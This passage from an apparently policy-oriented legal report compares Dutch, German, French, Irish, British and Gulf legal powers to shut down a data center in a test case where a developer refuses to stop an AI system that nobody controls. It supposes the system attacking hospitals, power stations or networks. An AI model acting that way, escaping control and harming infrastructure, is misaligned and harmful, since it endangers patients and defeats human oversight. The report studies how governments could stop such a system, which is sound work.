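Suppose the test site stood near Amsterdam. The 1952 Act defines goods as all things, "movable as well as immovable, tangible as well as intangible". The building and the chips clearly qualify. The model's weights probably do too, since the Nexperia order covered intellectual property. Computing sold as a service is harder to classify as a good, but officials could avoid that question by applying the order to the machines. The Act allows a minister to require a holder to change how a good is used, and switching off a server is such a change.

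The order could bind the landlord and the cloud company, because the Act covers anyone who owns, possesses or uses the goods. It could arguably bind the developer too, as a user of the chips. In its original form, the Act lets officials enter business premises, by force if necessary. If a holder disobeys, that version also lets the minister have the work done at the holder's expense and with its equipment, without prior warning in urgent cases. The holder's staff must help. Few other laws in this report would oblige a data center's own engineers to carry out the shutdown.

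The Act's purpose makes it hard to use for a shutdown, because a minister may act only to keep goods available, and a shutdown makes computing unavailable. Dutch administrative law forbids officials to use a power for any purpose other than the one parliament granted it for. The developer would point out that Karremans used the Act to keep factories running, and that the 1952 government worried about losing supplies.

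The government could reasonably point out that the Act does not say the minister's orders must concern the same good that he wants to keep available. If an AI system were disabling hospital equipment or power stations, the minister could say he was changing the use of some servers to keep those other goods available. This argument is stronger than the equivalent one under the US Defense Production Act, because the Dutch text expressly covers changes of use and doesn't depend on the word "allocate". But it needs evidence of a threat to particular supplies. Officials in the test case have none, so a Dutch court might well conclude that the minister was using a supply law as a general safety law.

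A freeze modeled on the Nexperia order would be much safer legally. It could forbid the developer to move its weights, chips or key staff out of the Netherlands while officials investigated. But it would not stop the system. If it were carelessly drafted to forbid any change in how the chips were used, it could require the cloud company to leave them on.

The state must compensate holders for damage an order causes. A week's shutdown of the whole site could cost the Dutch treasury about $89 million, based on the earlier central estimate of lost rental revenue, though the government's compensation rules might set a lower amount. The companies could file an objection with the minister and then go to court. Neither step would automatically suspend the order, but a judge could suspend it quickly.

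### Section 6 of Germany's Foreign Trade and Payments Act

Section 6 of Germany's Foreign Trade and Payments Act fits a shutdown better, because its purpose is to avert danger. It lets the economy ministry, with the agreement of the foreign and finance ministries, restrict a company's transactions or other acts in foreign trade, or order the company to do something. The danger must exist in the individual case and threaten an interest that the Act protects, such as Germany's essential security interests or public security. The order lapses after six months unless the government turns it into a general regulation.

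The ministry used this power against Gazprom Germania, a Berlin company that sold gas and controlled large storage sites. On Friday, April 1, 2022, five weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Russian gas company Gazprom announced that it had given up Gazprom Germania. A little-known Russian buyer had ordered the Berlin company's liquidation. Buyers from outside the EU need approval to acquire critical infrastructure in Germany, and this one had not obtained it.

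On Monday, April 4, the ministry transferred the shareholders' voting rights to the Federal Network Agency, which regulates energy and telecommunications. The agency could dismiss, appoint and instruct managers. The company's legal owner stayed the same, but the agency now controlled it. The government placed the trusteeship under a different law in June and nationalized the company in November.

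The case shows that section 6 can support a takeover of management as well as a ban. The law requires a foreign link, since the Act covers trade in goods, services, capital and payments with foreign countries, and other cross-border economic dealings. In Gazprom Germania's case, the link was a foreign buyer's acquisition of a German company.

A data center near Frankfurt could have an equally strong link to foreign trade. If the cloud company's German branch sold computing to a developer in California, it would be exporting a service, and the ministry could order the branch to stop supplying it. The Gulf fund's shares would add little, because they are an investment in an American company and involve no dealings with Germany. The link would be weaker if the developer bought its computing through a German subsidiary from another German company. The ministry would then have to rely on control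 by the foreign parent companies, or on data and model weights crossing the border. A court might accept that, or it might conclude that the ministry was using trade law to regulate a domestic contract.

Officials would still need to prove the danger. Harm confined to American hospitals would not obviously threaten public security in Germany, although the Act also protects the country's foreign relations. Under the Act, officials may interfere with existing contracts only when the purpose of the order would otherwise be in serious jeopardy. Banning one customer's system would meet this condition more easily than closing the whole site.

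### Trusteeship under the Energy Security Act

Germany's other takeover power is stronger but much narrower. In May 2022 parliament added section 17 to the Energy Security Act, a law from the 1970s oil crisis. The economy ministry can place a company under a trustee if the company or an affiliate operates critical energy infrastructure. There must also be a concrete danger that, without a trustee, the company will fail to do its job and energy supplies will suffer.

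On September 16, 2022, the ministry used section 17 to put two German subsidiaries of the Russian oil company Rosneft under the Federal Network Agency. The subsidiaries held stakes in three refineries and about 12 percent of Germany's refining capacity. Banks, insurers and suppliers were becoming unwilling to deal with them, which put the refineries' operation at risk.

Rosneft sued in the Federal Administrative Court, which hears such cases directly. On March 14, 2023, the court upheld the trusteeship. It agreed that the ministry could act without hearing Rosneft first, because advance warning might have given the company time to move assets. It also treated the trusteeship as a temporary limit on property rights rather than an expropriation. The judgment came almost six months after the order, about as long as the order was originally meant to last. The ministry kept renewing the trusteeship,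 and it was still in place three years later.

The ruling helps a government that wants to act first and defend itself later. But section 17 does not cover data centers, which German law places in the information technology sector. Using a lot of electricity doesn't make a company an energy supplier. A cloud company that also owned a large power plant might be covered, but the ministry would then have to show that the plant's output was at risk, and shutting down the computers would not reduce that risk.

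The Energy Security Act also lets the government ration electricity in a supply crisis. Like the Texas law on large customers, this power would help only during a real shortage.

### Why Germany's mobilization laws stay locked

Germany's Economic Safeguarding Act, an economic mobilization law from the 1960s, lets the federal government control how companies produce, supply and use goods and services in a defense crisis. But its main powers depend on article 80a of the constitution, which normally requires the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, to declare a state of tension, the stage before a possible armed attack, by two-thirds of the votes cast. Declaring a state of defense requires an actual or imminent attack, and the upper house must also agree.

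Parliament wrote these locks into the constitution in 1968. Many Germans feared emergency laws because presidents of the Weimar Republic had governed by decree before the Nazis took power, so legislators kept the decision from the executive. The Bundestag can also unlock a particular law by a special vote without declaring a state of tension, and a NATO decision can do so with the government's consent. These routes are easier but still meant for an external military threat. Germany has never declared a state of tension or defense, and an American company's accident near Frankfurt would not plausibly lead it to do so.

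### The powers compared

The shortest times below assume that officials have the evidence and a draft ready.

| Power | Who decides | Shortest time to effect | Duration | Compensation | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch Goods Availability Act | Any minister, with the economics minister's agreement | Hours (five days for Nexperia) | As stated in the order (one year for Nexperia) | The state pays for damage | Objection to the minister, then the courts |
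| Dutch Enterprise Chamber | Judges, if someone entitled to petition asks | About a day | As long as the proceedings last | None from the state | Supreme Court, on points of law |
| German Foreign Trade and Payments Act, section 6 | Economy ministry, with the foreign and finance ministries' agreement | About a day (three days for Gazprom Germania) | Six months | The Act doesn't provide any | Administrative courts |
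| German Energy Security Act, section 17 | Economy ministry | About a day | Six months, renewable | None for the trusteeship itself | Federal Administrative Court |
| German Economic Safeguarding Act | Federal government, normally after a Bundestag vote | Probably days | While the constitutional conditions last | Only if a measure amounts to expropriation | Administrative courts |

### Taking over management or ordering a stop

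In the test case, banning the cloud company from serving the developer would almost certainly be quicker than taking control through a trustee. The German ministry could sign a ban as fast as it could appoint a trustee, and the cloud company could begin to comply as soon as it received the ban. A trustee would first have to find out who ran the site, replace or instruct the managers, and persuade the staff that the new instructions were valid. The government would also have little reason to remove the cloud company's managers, because the company has no quarrel with it.

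A takeover might not give the government technical control. An American cloud company may manage its German machines from the United States, with passwords and software that the local subsidiary doesn't hold. A German trustee could then have authority over the subsidiary but not over the parent's systems. Nexperia's Dutch managers had a similar problem when they lost control of Chinese subsidiaries that they had the legal right to direct. The trustee could still send engineers to disconnect the power inside the building, but officials enforcing a stop order could do that without a takeover.

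Taking over the developer would be more useful, because it is the company refusing to stop. But neither country's law would readily apply to the management of a company based in California. If the developer had a Dutch subsidiary that ran the system, prosecutors could ask the Enterprise Chamber to investigate the subsidiary on public-interest grounds, and the court could install a new director within days. Prosecutors would have to show that the subsidiary was badly run. Refusing to stop an AI system that nobody controls might be enough, though the court would need to hear the developer's side.

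After a takeover, new managers can switch off machines as a business decision, even if no statute authorizes officials to order a shutdown. But managers appointed by the Dutch Enterprise Chamber must serve the company's interests, and a German trustee must keep to the purpose of the order that created the role. A Dutch director could defend a shutdown as a way to protect the company from ruinous lawsuits, but not simply because a minister had asked for it.

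Taking over management makes most sense as a second step, if the operator has ignored a stop order or its own directors have asked for help, as Nexperia's did. For the first few hours, the German ministry's best option is a section 6 order to the cloud company. The Goods Availability Act gives the Dutch minister no equally secure power to order a stop, so the minister might have to rely on the police and emergency laws instead.

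## Do European states of emergency and police powers cover data centers?

In Germany and France, local officials can already use ordinary police powers to stop a dangerous activity on private property, and these powers are broad enough to cover a data center. British ministers would have to write emergency regulations first, which might take a day. Ireland has no general emergency statute for peacetime, so its government would probably need a court order or a new law. The table covers cases where officials have evidence of the danger and a draft order ready.

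| Host state | Main power | Who decides | Legal speed | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | General clause in state police law | Police or local safety authority | Hours | People and property in one state, including an innocent operator |
| France | Prefect's requisition order | Prefect, the government's local representative | Hours | People, property and services in one *département* |
| Ireland | New act of parliament | Both houses and the president | One or two days | Whatever the act covers |
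| United Kingdom | Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | The king on ministers' advice, or a senior minister | About a day | Almost any person or property in the affected area |

### Germany's general clause

German police law applies without a declared emergency. Each of the sixteen states has its own police act with a general clause. In Hesse, which includes Frankfurt, that clause is section 11. It lets the police and local safety authorities take the measures necessary to avert a danger to public security or order in an individual case. Public security covers people's lives, health and property, the working of the state, and compliance with the law.

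The danger must be concrete, meaning the situation will probably lead to harm soon if nobody intervenes. German courts require less probability when the possible harm is greater, so an official can act on a much smaller chance of a hospital network collapsing than of a window breaking. This rule suits a rare catastrophe better than the American test for an injunction, under which irreparable harm must be likely. The official still needs facts about the particular system, and general warnings about AI would not be enough.

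When the police have signs of a danger but can't tell whether it is real, as in the test case, courts generally let them investigate and take provisional steps. A judge might therefore accept an order to pause the system for two days while engineers examine it, but reject an order to close the site until further notice.

Under the Hessian act, the person who controls a dangerous object must deal with the danger even if someone else caused it. The cloud company controls the chips, so officials could order it to switch them off. If the company argued that the danger came from the developer's software rather than the chips, officials could rely on another section, which lets them call on an uninvolved person if a serious danger is imminent and they can't avert it in time by other means. The state would then have to compensate the company.

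A police officer can give such an order orally and without a hearing. If the company refuses, the police can enter the building and have a technician disconnect the machines. Filing a legal challenge doesn't suspend an urgent police order, but an administrative court can suspend it within days.

The general clause is a less secure basis for a long closure. In 2020 some German courts doubted that a similarly broad clause in the infection law could support months of business closures, and that November parliament added a list of specific measures to the law. An order under the general clause also applies only within the state that issues it. If the developer moved its system to a data center in Bavaria, Bavarian officials would have to issue their own order.

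### The raid at Traben-Trarbach

German police have shut down a data center, but they used criminal law. On September 26, 2019, about 650 officers raided a former military bunker in Traben-Trarbach, Rhineland-Palatinate, where a Dutch businessman and his associates ran servers for customers who included dark-web drug markets. Police arrested seven people and reported seizing about 200 servers.

The operation took hours, but the investigation before it had lasted nearly five years. Criminal seizure applies when someone has probably committed an offense. A judge must normally approve it, although prosecutors can act alone if waiting would endanger the evidence. Officials can use the police clause to prevent harm that has not yet happened, so they need neither a suspect nor a judge's approval.

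The trial also showed how hard it is to hold a data center operator responsible for what its customers do. In December 2021 a court in Trier convicted eight people of forming or joining a criminal organization, but it acquitted them of aiding the roughly 249,000 offenses customers had committed through the servers. In the test case, prosecutors would have little basis for a raid, but the police could still act against a concrete danger.

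### French prefects and requisitions

France's closest equivalent power belongs to the prefect, who represents the national government in each *département*. Under article L. 2215-1 of the local government code, a prefect can requisition any property or service in an urgent case when an actual or foreseeable threat to public order or safety requires it. The prefect can also call up the people needed to operate the property and order "any useful measure" until the threat ends. These powers apply only once the prefect's own means have proved inadequate.

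This wording allows more than taking property for the state's use. A prefect could order the cloud company to switch off the chips and could requisition its engineers to do it. The order must be in writing, give reasons and state how long it will last, but officials could prepare one in hours. If the company refused, the prefect could have it carried out by force. The power fits the test case reasonably well because the threat need only be foreseeable, though officials would have to justify their forecast.

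Courts can review such an order quickly. During a strike in October 2010, a prefect requisitioned workers at the Grandpuits refinery near Paris. A court in Melun suspended the order because it covered nearly the whole staff, and the prefect issued a narrower one within hours. A court would also be less likely to suspend a prefect's order against the test site if it covered only the developer's system.

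France's national government has a separate requisition power in the defense code, which parliament rewrote in August 2023 to replace rules dating largely from 1938 and 1959. The Council of Ministers, France's cabinet, can authorize requisitions by decree when a current or foreseeable threat affects activities essential to the life of the nation, the protection of the population, or certain other vital interests. In urgent cases, the prime minister can act alone if national defense interests justify it. The decree can cover people, companies, property and services anywhere in France, so one decree could bind several cloud companies that hosted copies of the same model.

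These requisitions must be necessary to counter the threat and proportionate to it. The developer could argue that the state requisitions property to use it, as in the United States. The government could answer that the code allows requisitions to counter a threat, which might require it to take control of machines and leave them off. The state would owe compensation for direct material losses, but generally not for lost profits.

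Declaring a state of emergency would add little to the French government's power over data centers. Under the law of April 3, 1955, the Council of Ministers can declare one when serious breaches of public order create an imminent peril, or when an event amounts to a public calamity. It lasts twelve days unless parliament extends it. Officials can then close theaters, bars and meeting places and restrict people's movements, but the law has no equivalent provision for industrial sites. A state of emergency also allows requisitions, but the government can now order those without declaring one.

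### The TikTok block in New Caledonia

The French government can sometimes act without a statute when none fits. Prime Minister Gabriel Attal did so in May 2024 after riots in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, over a plan to change who could vote in local elections. Several people died, armed groups attacked drivers at roadblocks, and prisoners mutinied in Nouméa. According to The Local, Attal said people were using TikTok to organize and encourage the violence.

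According to the judgment of the Conseil d'État (2025), France's highest administrative court, Attal decided to block the app on May 14, the day after the riots began. The territory's telecommunications operator helped apply the block the next day. The government declared a state of emergency from 8 p.m. Paris time on May 15. The block lasted until May 29.

The 1955 law did not authorize this. It lets the interior minister interrupt an online service that incites or glorifies terrorism, but Attal's reasons were unrelated to terrorism. He relied on the doctrine of exceptional circumstances, which judges developed during the First World War, as heise online's *Without a law* explains.

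Two civil liberties groups and several residents challenged the block. On May 23 an urgent applications judge refused to suspend it because the challengers had not shown that it caused them immediate and concrete harm (summarized in the Conseil d'État's *TikTok in New Caledonia*). La Quadrature du Net, one of the groups, complains in *TikTok censorship in New Caledonia* that the judge accepted the government's assurance that the block would soon end. TikTok became available again more than 24 hours after the state of emergency expired.

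The full court annulled Attal's decision on April 1, 2025, but it accepted most of the government's legal argument. In exceptional circumstances, such as a grave breakdown of public order or an immediate threat to essential services, officials who cannot act under the existing rules can take urgent measures that are indispensable to deal with the situation. The judges held that the case law behind this power was well enough established to satisfy the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires a legal basis for restrictions on free expression.

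The Conseil d'État also held that officials may cut off an online service completely only if no less restrictive technical option is immediately available, and only for as long as they need to find one and put it in place. Attal's order had no end date and depended only on whether the unrest continued. It didn't require officials to look for a narrower measure, such as disabling some of TikTok's features, so the court found it disproportionate.

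The doctrine would let a prime minister order a shutdown anywhere in France within a day, perhaps faster than the cabinet could meet. But if the government knows which building to close, it would struggle to show that it can't act under the existing rules, because the prefect already has a suitable power. The doctrine would be more useful against a system hosted abroad that people in France are using. In either case, the order should expire after a few days and require officials to keep looking for a narrower option. The TikTok ruling came ten months after the block ended, so a government worried mainly about the next 48 hours might accept the risk of losing in court.

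### Ireland's missing emergency statute

Ireland hosts an unusually large amount of computing for its size. Its statistics office found that data centers used 22 percent of the country's metered electricity in 2024.

The emergency clause in the Irish constitution, article 28.3.3°, is meant for war. It protects a law from constitutional challenge if the law states that its purpose is to secure public safety and preserve the state in time of war or armed rebellion. "Time of war" can include a foreign conflict that Ireland takes no part in, if both houses of parliament resolve that it has created a national emergency affecting the state's vital interests. The houses passed such a resolution in 1939, at the start of the Second World War, and another in 1976 over the violence in Northern Ireland. They ended the second in 1995.

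The clause gives ministers powers only if parliament passes a law. An American company's loss of control would also not count as an armed conflict. Ireland lacks a general civil emergency act for peacetime. When COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, parliament had to amend a 1947 health law before ministers could restrict movement and events.

Ireland can, however, pass a law overnight. On the night of February 6, 2013, the government introduced a bill to liquidate the Irish Bank Resolution Corporation, a failed state-owned bank. Both houses passed it that night and the president signed it the next morning. A law to stop one AI system could probably pass as quickly if the main parties agreed. The developer would have a stronger constitutional case against such a law than the bank would have had, because the constitution protects private property and the state owned the bank. Ministers could also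 ask the High Court for an urgent injunction, which a judge can grant within hours, but they would need a legal claim and evidence.

Regulators can impose some narrower demands on data centers. Since 2021 Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, has told the grid companies to consider whether a new data center can generate its own power and reduce its demand when the grid is under strain. EirGrid, which runs the high-voltage network, can require demand to be cut to protect the system. These powers, like those in Texas, depend on the condition of the grid and give EirGrid no authority to judge whether an AI system is safe.

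Irish policy may even make a power cut less effective. In December 2025 the regulator decided that new data centers must provide generation or storage to match their demand, so these sites could keep running after EirGrid disconnected them. The Environmental Protection Agency licenses large sets of backup generators and can ask the High Court to stop an operator that breaches its license, but it would have no grounds to do so if the operator ran them lawfully.

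In the test case, Irish officials could act within a day only if a judge agreed with them or parliament sat through the night. They might also be able to issue an instruction under the EU's NIS2 directive if the cloud company has its main European establishment in Ireland, but they would face the difficulties already described.

### The United Kingdom's Civil Contingencies Act

Of the four governments, Britain's has the broadest emergency power. Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows emergency regulations that do almost anything an act of Parliament could do. The king normally makes them on ministers' advice, but a senior minister, such as the prime minister or a secretary of state, can make them alone if waiting for the king would cause serious delay.

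Ministers can make emergency rules only when an event or situation threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the United Kingdom, or when war or terrorism threatens serious damage to its security. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life and disruption of energy, money, communications or health services. The emergency must have occurred, be under way or be about to occur. Ministers must also find that they need new rules urgently and that existing laws would be too slow or might not be effective enough.

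Regulations can prohibit an activity, let officials enter premises, and provide for the requisition, confiscation or destruction of property "with or without compensation". If the test site were near London, ministers could order the cloud company to turn off the chips and authorize engineers to do it if the company refused. Ministers wouldn't face the American argument over whether a power to take machines includes a power to leave them idle. The regulations could also cover every other British site where the developer had a copy.

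Ministers must lay the regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable. The regulations lapse seven days later unless both houses approve them. Even with approval they lapse after 30 days, although ministers can make new ones. They must be proportionate and compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, and a court can strike them down. The regulations can't create an offense that carries more than three months in prison, so ministers might depend on direct enforcement if the company resisted.

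Officials could probably draft and sign the regulations within a day. But no government had used Part 2 by the end of the COVID-19 pandemic, and ministers would hesitate to use it for the first time over a disputed fault at one company. In the test case, they would have to explain what serious damage was about to occur. Uncertainty about what the system will do might persuade a cabinet, but it doesn't clearly meet the statutory test.

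A minister who wanted only to disconnect the site could use section 132 of the Communications Act 2003. If public safety or national security requires it, the minister can direct the communications regulator, Ofcom, to suspend or restrict a company's right to provide a network or service. Unlike the American power over fiber lines, this power doesn't require a war or the threat of one. An order aimed at a carrier could affect its other customers, so Ofcom would need to limit the restriction to the lines serving the site.

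### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the UK government introduced in November 2025, could give ministers a more direct route. The House of Commons passed it on June 16, 2026, and a Lords committee began examining it on September 1, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The bill would extend the country's cybersecurity rules to data centers, managed service providers and critical suppliers (Shelby, 2026, *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*). It would not cover every data center, but a 300-megawatt commercial site would be far above the government's proposed one-megawatt threshold.

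Part 4 of the bill would let a minister give a regulated company directions for national security purposes. When the government announced the bill, it gave isolating high-risk systems as an example. A minister might therefore be able to tell the cloud company to disconnect the developer's system, especially if the system were attacking other networks. An order to close the whole site would be harder to justify under a power designed to protect networks from cyber threats.

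Some directions might stay partly secret. On February 10 a minister assured the Conservative MP Ben Spencer that someone in Parliament could scrutinize even redacted directions. Spencer raised the issue again two weeks later, after receiving a letter about it (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate*, 2026).

The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an explicit shutdown power in new clause 12, set out in UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026). The clause had supporters from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party. The Commons debated it on June 16 but sent the bill to the Lords without it. In August, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, tabled a revised version, which appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

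The Clement-Jones clause would let ministers make regulations giving them "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of a data center or a widely deployed AI system. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that a relevant network or information system had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. The definition of catastrophic risk includes large-scale disruption of essential services and severe, large-scale harm to human life.

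Operators would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular drills. Breaking these rules could bring up to two years in prison. The regulations could also let officials close premises or turn off systems themselves if they reasonably believed that an operator was breaking the rules or about to do so. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of a shutdown direction. If officials acted directly, the company could then ask the High Court to cancel the requirements or order compensation.

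Sobel's version covered only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to providers of essential services. It would not have covered a system that the developer used only internally, which matters for the test case. The Lords version also covers a compromise caused by any AI system "operating from data centres". Officials would still have to identify a compromised network. They might argue that the data center's own network qualified, but a developer's loss of control doesn't by itself prove that.

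Clement-Jones called the power a "vital safety net", according to a BBC report quoted in Kelly's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026). The government rejected the proposal in September. It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available or developers built similar ones elsewhere, according to the BBC report in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). That objection is good when copies are running abroad, but weaker when the dangerous system runs at a British site, because closing the site would at least stop that copy.

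On October 19 the British government proposed its own amendment on AI companies, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the amendment would give ministers broad discretion to inspect the companies and require them to test their models, with sanctions for those that refused. A foreign developer could be covered if a British energy company or data center used its model.

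Smith expected the debate on October 26 to be the only real chance to scrutinize the clause. The inspection powers she describes might help officials prove that the developer had lost control, but ministers would still need either a national security direction under the bill or regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act to close the test site. They could use a direction only if the bill became law and a court read Part 4 broadly enough.

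## What can the governments of the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia order?

Either government could probably shut down a data center within hours of deciding to. Both have broad emergency laws, neither has to wait for an elected parliament, and state-controlled companies supply much of the land, electricity and network capacity that a large site needs. But their powers have limits. The UAE can't declare martial law unless at least five of its seven rulers agree. Both countries' basic laws require compensation when the state takes private property, and officials can't get an American cloud company's passwords just by issuing a decree.

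Officials in each country could use emergency law, an ordinary government power, or the state's position as an owner.

| Basis for acting | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency law | Martial law, which the rulers of the emirates must approve | A state of emergency, or urgent measures by the king |
| Ordinary government power | A decree-law by the president and cabinet, or an order by an emirate's own authorities | A royal order, or a decision by the communications regulator |
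| Ownership | Instructions to Abu Dhabi's data center, energy and investment companies | Instructions to Humain and other companies that the state's investment fund owns |

### Martial law in the UAE

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, each with a hereditary ruler. The rulers form the Federal Supreme Council, which elects one of them president. Mohamed bin Zayed, president since 2022, also rules Abu Dhabi, where the country plans its largest AI data centers.

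Under *The Constitution of The United Arab Emirates*, the president proposes martial law, the cabinet approves it and the Supreme Council ratifies the decree. Five rulers must vote in favor, including those of Abu Dhabi and Dubai, so Dubai has a veto. The Supreme Council can let the president and cabinet issue some urgent decrees in its absence, but not a martial law decree. The Federal National Council, an advisory assembly, receives the decree only afterward. The constitution sets no waiting period, so the rulers could perhaps agree in an evening, but how long they would take in practice is undocumented.

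The UAE's *Federal Law No. (11) of 2009 Concerning Martial Laws* lists four grounds for martial law: war or signs of it; turmoil that would probably spread to the country or seriously affect its security, economy or politics; a public disaster or epidemic; and the needs of the armed forces. The government adopted the law as a contingency, according to The National's *Government joins ranks of nations with power to declare martial law*.

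The decree names a civil or military body to run the country or the affected area. That body can temporarily seize any "facility, institution, company, store, building, or movable item". It can also forbid people to do certain things, assign them tasks, and impose any other measure it considers appropriate for public security. It could therefore order a cloud company to switch off its chips.

Private companies must carry out all the body's orders, and everyone must help as far as they are able, which would include the site's engineers. An earlier translation, *Federal Law No. (11) of 2009 concerning Martial Law*, lacks the clause on private companies, so that clause was probably added by a later amendment. Soldiers and police can use force. The maximum fine for disobedience is only 100,000 dirhams (about $27,000), but the cloud company's local managers would worry more about immediate arrest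 and up to two years in prison.

Martial law lasts up to six months at a time. Owners keep a right to "appropriate compensation" for seized property, but the law gives no formula for it. The special martial courts don't accept civil claims, so a company would have to seek payment elsewhere. It also couldn't expect much protection from those courts if prosecutors charged its managers, because the body that issues the orders picks the judges and nobody can appeal their verdicts.

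The test case doesn't fit the triggers well, because no disaster has happened. Officials would have to describe a disputed loss of control at one company as turmoil likely to do serious damage. But the law gives the company no way to challenge the declaration, so the rulers' opinion would probably be final.

### Decree-laws and mobilization

The president can act faster, without the other rulers' prior agreement. If legislation is urgently needed while the Supreme Council is in recess, he and the cabinet can issue a decree with the force of law. They must send it to the Council within a week, and it lapses if the Council doesn't approve it. The Council meets only occasionally, so the recess condition is easy to satisfy. A decree-law ordering one AI system to stop could probably take effect within a day.

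In the UAE, a decree-law must comply with the constitution, which only martial law can suspend. Article 21 allows the state to take private property only in the public interest, under a law, and for fair payment. Article 39 requires a court judgment before the state can confiscate property. The government could therefore lawfully use a decree-law to order a pause, or to take the chips and pay for them, but not to confiscate them as a punishment.

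The UAE also has a mobilization law, which its *Federal Law of 2014 on the National and Reserve Service* (2014) cites as Federal Decree-Law 3 of 2009. The National's *If the UAE came under attack* reported that the law covers attacks on the country, foreign security developments that directly affect it, and internal unrest. In these cases, the state can take fuel, food, vehicles, property and factories for "fair compensation". A council of top political and military leaders, chaired by the president, enforces much of the law.

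The mobilization law would give the government a strong claim to a data center that the army needed. It is less suited to a shutdown, because the measures the newspaper describes mostly concern supplies for a war effort. An official who took over a site just to shut it down would face the same objection as an American official using the DPA, though a judge probably wouldn't act on it.

### The emergency and civil defense authorities

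The UAE's National Emergency, Crisis and Disasters Management Authority, which dates from 2011, mainly coordinates other agencies, but it can also announce closures. In March 2020 the authority and the health ministry announced that shopping malls would close for two weeks because of COVID-19, starting 48 hours later. The government closed the malls without declaring martial law.

The UAE's *Federal Decree by Law No. (8) of 2025* (2025) created a federal authority for civil defense (firefighting, rescue and evacuation) from January 2026. The decree covers any man-made event that disrupts normal life, which could include an AI system attacking hospitals, but it doesn't expressly let the authority close or take over a private facility.

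The 2025 decree may be a step back from the law it repealed, the UAE's *Federal Decree-Law of 2024 on the Reorganization of the Civil Defence Authority*. The 2024 law had placed civil defense under the national emergency authority. It let officials use private property in an emergency and pay for any damage, according to Mondaq's *Understanding the New Civil Defence Authority and Its Regulations*. The 2025 decree leaves each emirate's own civil defense powers intact and gives people 60 days to claim compensation for damage from civil defense operations.

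### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

A Gulf fire service switched off a data center in 2026. On March 1, the day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, objects hit an Amazon Web Services site in the UAE at about 4:30 p.m. and started a fire, according to a 9:41 p.m. company update reported in Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted*. Amazon's statement, quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, said the fire department had "shut off power to the facility and generators". Amazon was still awaiting permission to turn the power back on.

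The main weakness of an order to an electricity company is that it leaves a site's generators running, but the firefighters shut off both the generators and the grid supply. They apparently acted within hours, and the operator accepted that it needed permission to restart. But they were putting out a fire, which fire services everywhere can do, and Amazon had no reason to resist. The episode is therefore better evidence that officials can physically cut a site's power than that they have legal authority to do so because of the software running there.

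By March 2, a second group of Amazon data centers in the UAE had lost power, and Amazon's services in Bahrain were also failing (Arab News, *Amazon’s AWS reports outage after UAE data center struck by ‘objects’*, 2026). Amazon blamed local power problems. It is unclear whether officials ordered any of those power cuts. In September, Amazon said it couldn't restart several damaged sites in the two countries (Geo News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres*, 2026). That long outage resulted from physical damage rather than a government order.

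### Federal and local powers

The UAE's constitution gives the federal government exclusive power over defense, telecommunications, electricity services and protection of the country from internal and external threats. It also gives the federal government the main power to legislate on expropriation. The emirates maintain order in their own territory and keep all remaining powers, but federal law prevails when it conflicts with emirate law.

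Formally, a shutdown for national security is a federal decision, while Abu Dhabi's police could respond to an ordinary danger at the site. The distinction matters little in Abu Dhabi, because the same man leads both governments. It would matter more in Dubai, whose ruler is the federal prime minister and would normally take part in issuing a decree-law. If he opposed one, he could later prevent the Supreme Council from approving it.

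### Do the financial free zones limit federal powers?

The UAE has two financial free zones, Abu Dhabi Global Market and the Dubai International Financial Centre, with their own courts and commercial laws. Abu Dhabi's zone applies English common law directly. Foreign investors like the zones because they can litigate in English before experienced common-law judges.

The zones don't protect a data center from a security order. Article 121 of the constitution allows federal legislation to set the extent of the zones' exemption from federal law, and a 2004 statute exempts them only from federal civil and commercial law. Federal criminal law still applies there, as do security measures such as martial law. A large data center is also unlikely to be inside a zone, because Abu Dhabi's zone covers two islands in the city. More often, the company that owns the site is registered in the zone, or the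 parties to the lease choose the zone's courts.

Those courts could still decide who bears the cost. If a landlord cut off the cloud company because its government shareholder had asked it to by phone, a judge could treat that as an ordinary breach of contract and award damages or even order the landlord to restore service. A formal government order would give the landlord a much better defense, because large contracts commonly excuse a party when the government prevents it from performing.

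The cloud company would answer that a state-owned landlord can't be excused by an order from its own owner. English law gives that argument only limited support. In *Czarnikow v. Rolimpex* (1978), a Polish state company failed to deliver sugar because the Polish government had banned exports. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, excused the company because it was legally separate from the government and hadn't colluded in the ban. An Abu Dhabi landlord could rely on the same reasoning if it had no part in the government's decision.

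### What Abu Dhabi could do as an owner

Abu Dhabi's government can influence much of a data center's supply chain without declaring an emergency. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, owns most of Khazna, the UAE's largest data center company. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser, chairs both G42 and MGX, a state-backed fund that invests in American AI developers. Abu Dhabi's government also holds a large majority of TAQA, the utility that owns the emirate's electricity network.

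| Company | What it could do | What it couldn't do |
|---|---|---|
| Data center owner, such as Khazna | Deny access, or cut the power and cooling it supplies | Log in to the tenant's computers |
| Utility, such as TAQA | Disconnect the grid supply | Stop the tenant's generators |
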